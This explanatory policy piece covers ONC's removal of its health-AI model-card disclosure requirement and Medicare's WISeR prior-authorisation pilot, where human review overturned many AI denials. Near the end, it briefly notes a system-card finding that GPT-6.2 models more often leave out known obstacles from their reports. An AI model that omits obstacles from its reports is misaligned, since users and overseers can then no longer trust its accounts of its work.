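On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule that removes the requirement, effective 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened these model cards during care. ONC also argued that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification criteria, at $1.55 billion.

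Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but gives no figure. Even a precise count would be hard to interpret, because some clinicians may not have had access. Each organisation decided who could see the information, where and when, so ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A useful card could have gone unread because a hospital had buried it deep in its menus or never switched it on.

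When ONC first proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The requirement had been in force for only about a year. A lack of evidence after so short a time is a reason to run a trial, but only a weak reason to conclude that the information was useless.

Bedside use may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some identified the cards' real readers as the hospital teams that govern, buy and monitor software. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. The comparison suits a buyer, who can read the label before choosing a product, better than a doctor responding to a sepsis alert, who has to decide about one patient using a tool that someone else chose.

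### What reaches users through other readers

A hospital committee that rejects a badly tested tool after reading its model card protects patients who have never heard of model cards. Such benefits through expert readers are plausible in theory, but they are harder to record than how often users click on a disclosure.

Detailed records reached the public in this way in October 2026. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and released a second set on 27 October.

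According to Nonalgorithmic, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers in the first three months, without saying so publicly. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. On those figures, reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The suppliers earn part of their pay from the savings from denials.

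Individual patients could not have worked out these figures from their own letters. But the case is only partial evidence that a detailed disclosure helps users indirectly. The information came from government records that a campaign group had to sue for, whereas developers choose to publish system cards. The release also does not show that fewer patients were wrongly denied treatment afterwards. A patient who learns that reviewers often overrule the AI still does not know whether a particular denial is wrong, though the figure is a good reason to ask for a review.

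Mowshowitz's commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card is closer to the usual idea of a tiered AI disclosure. But there is no record of how many users learned from it that the models more often leave out known obstacles, or how many began checking the models' reports more carefully.

Hospitals that still want the 31 types of information will soon have to ask for them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. The number that do will be a better measure of how much hospital committees valued the cards than how often doctors opened them.
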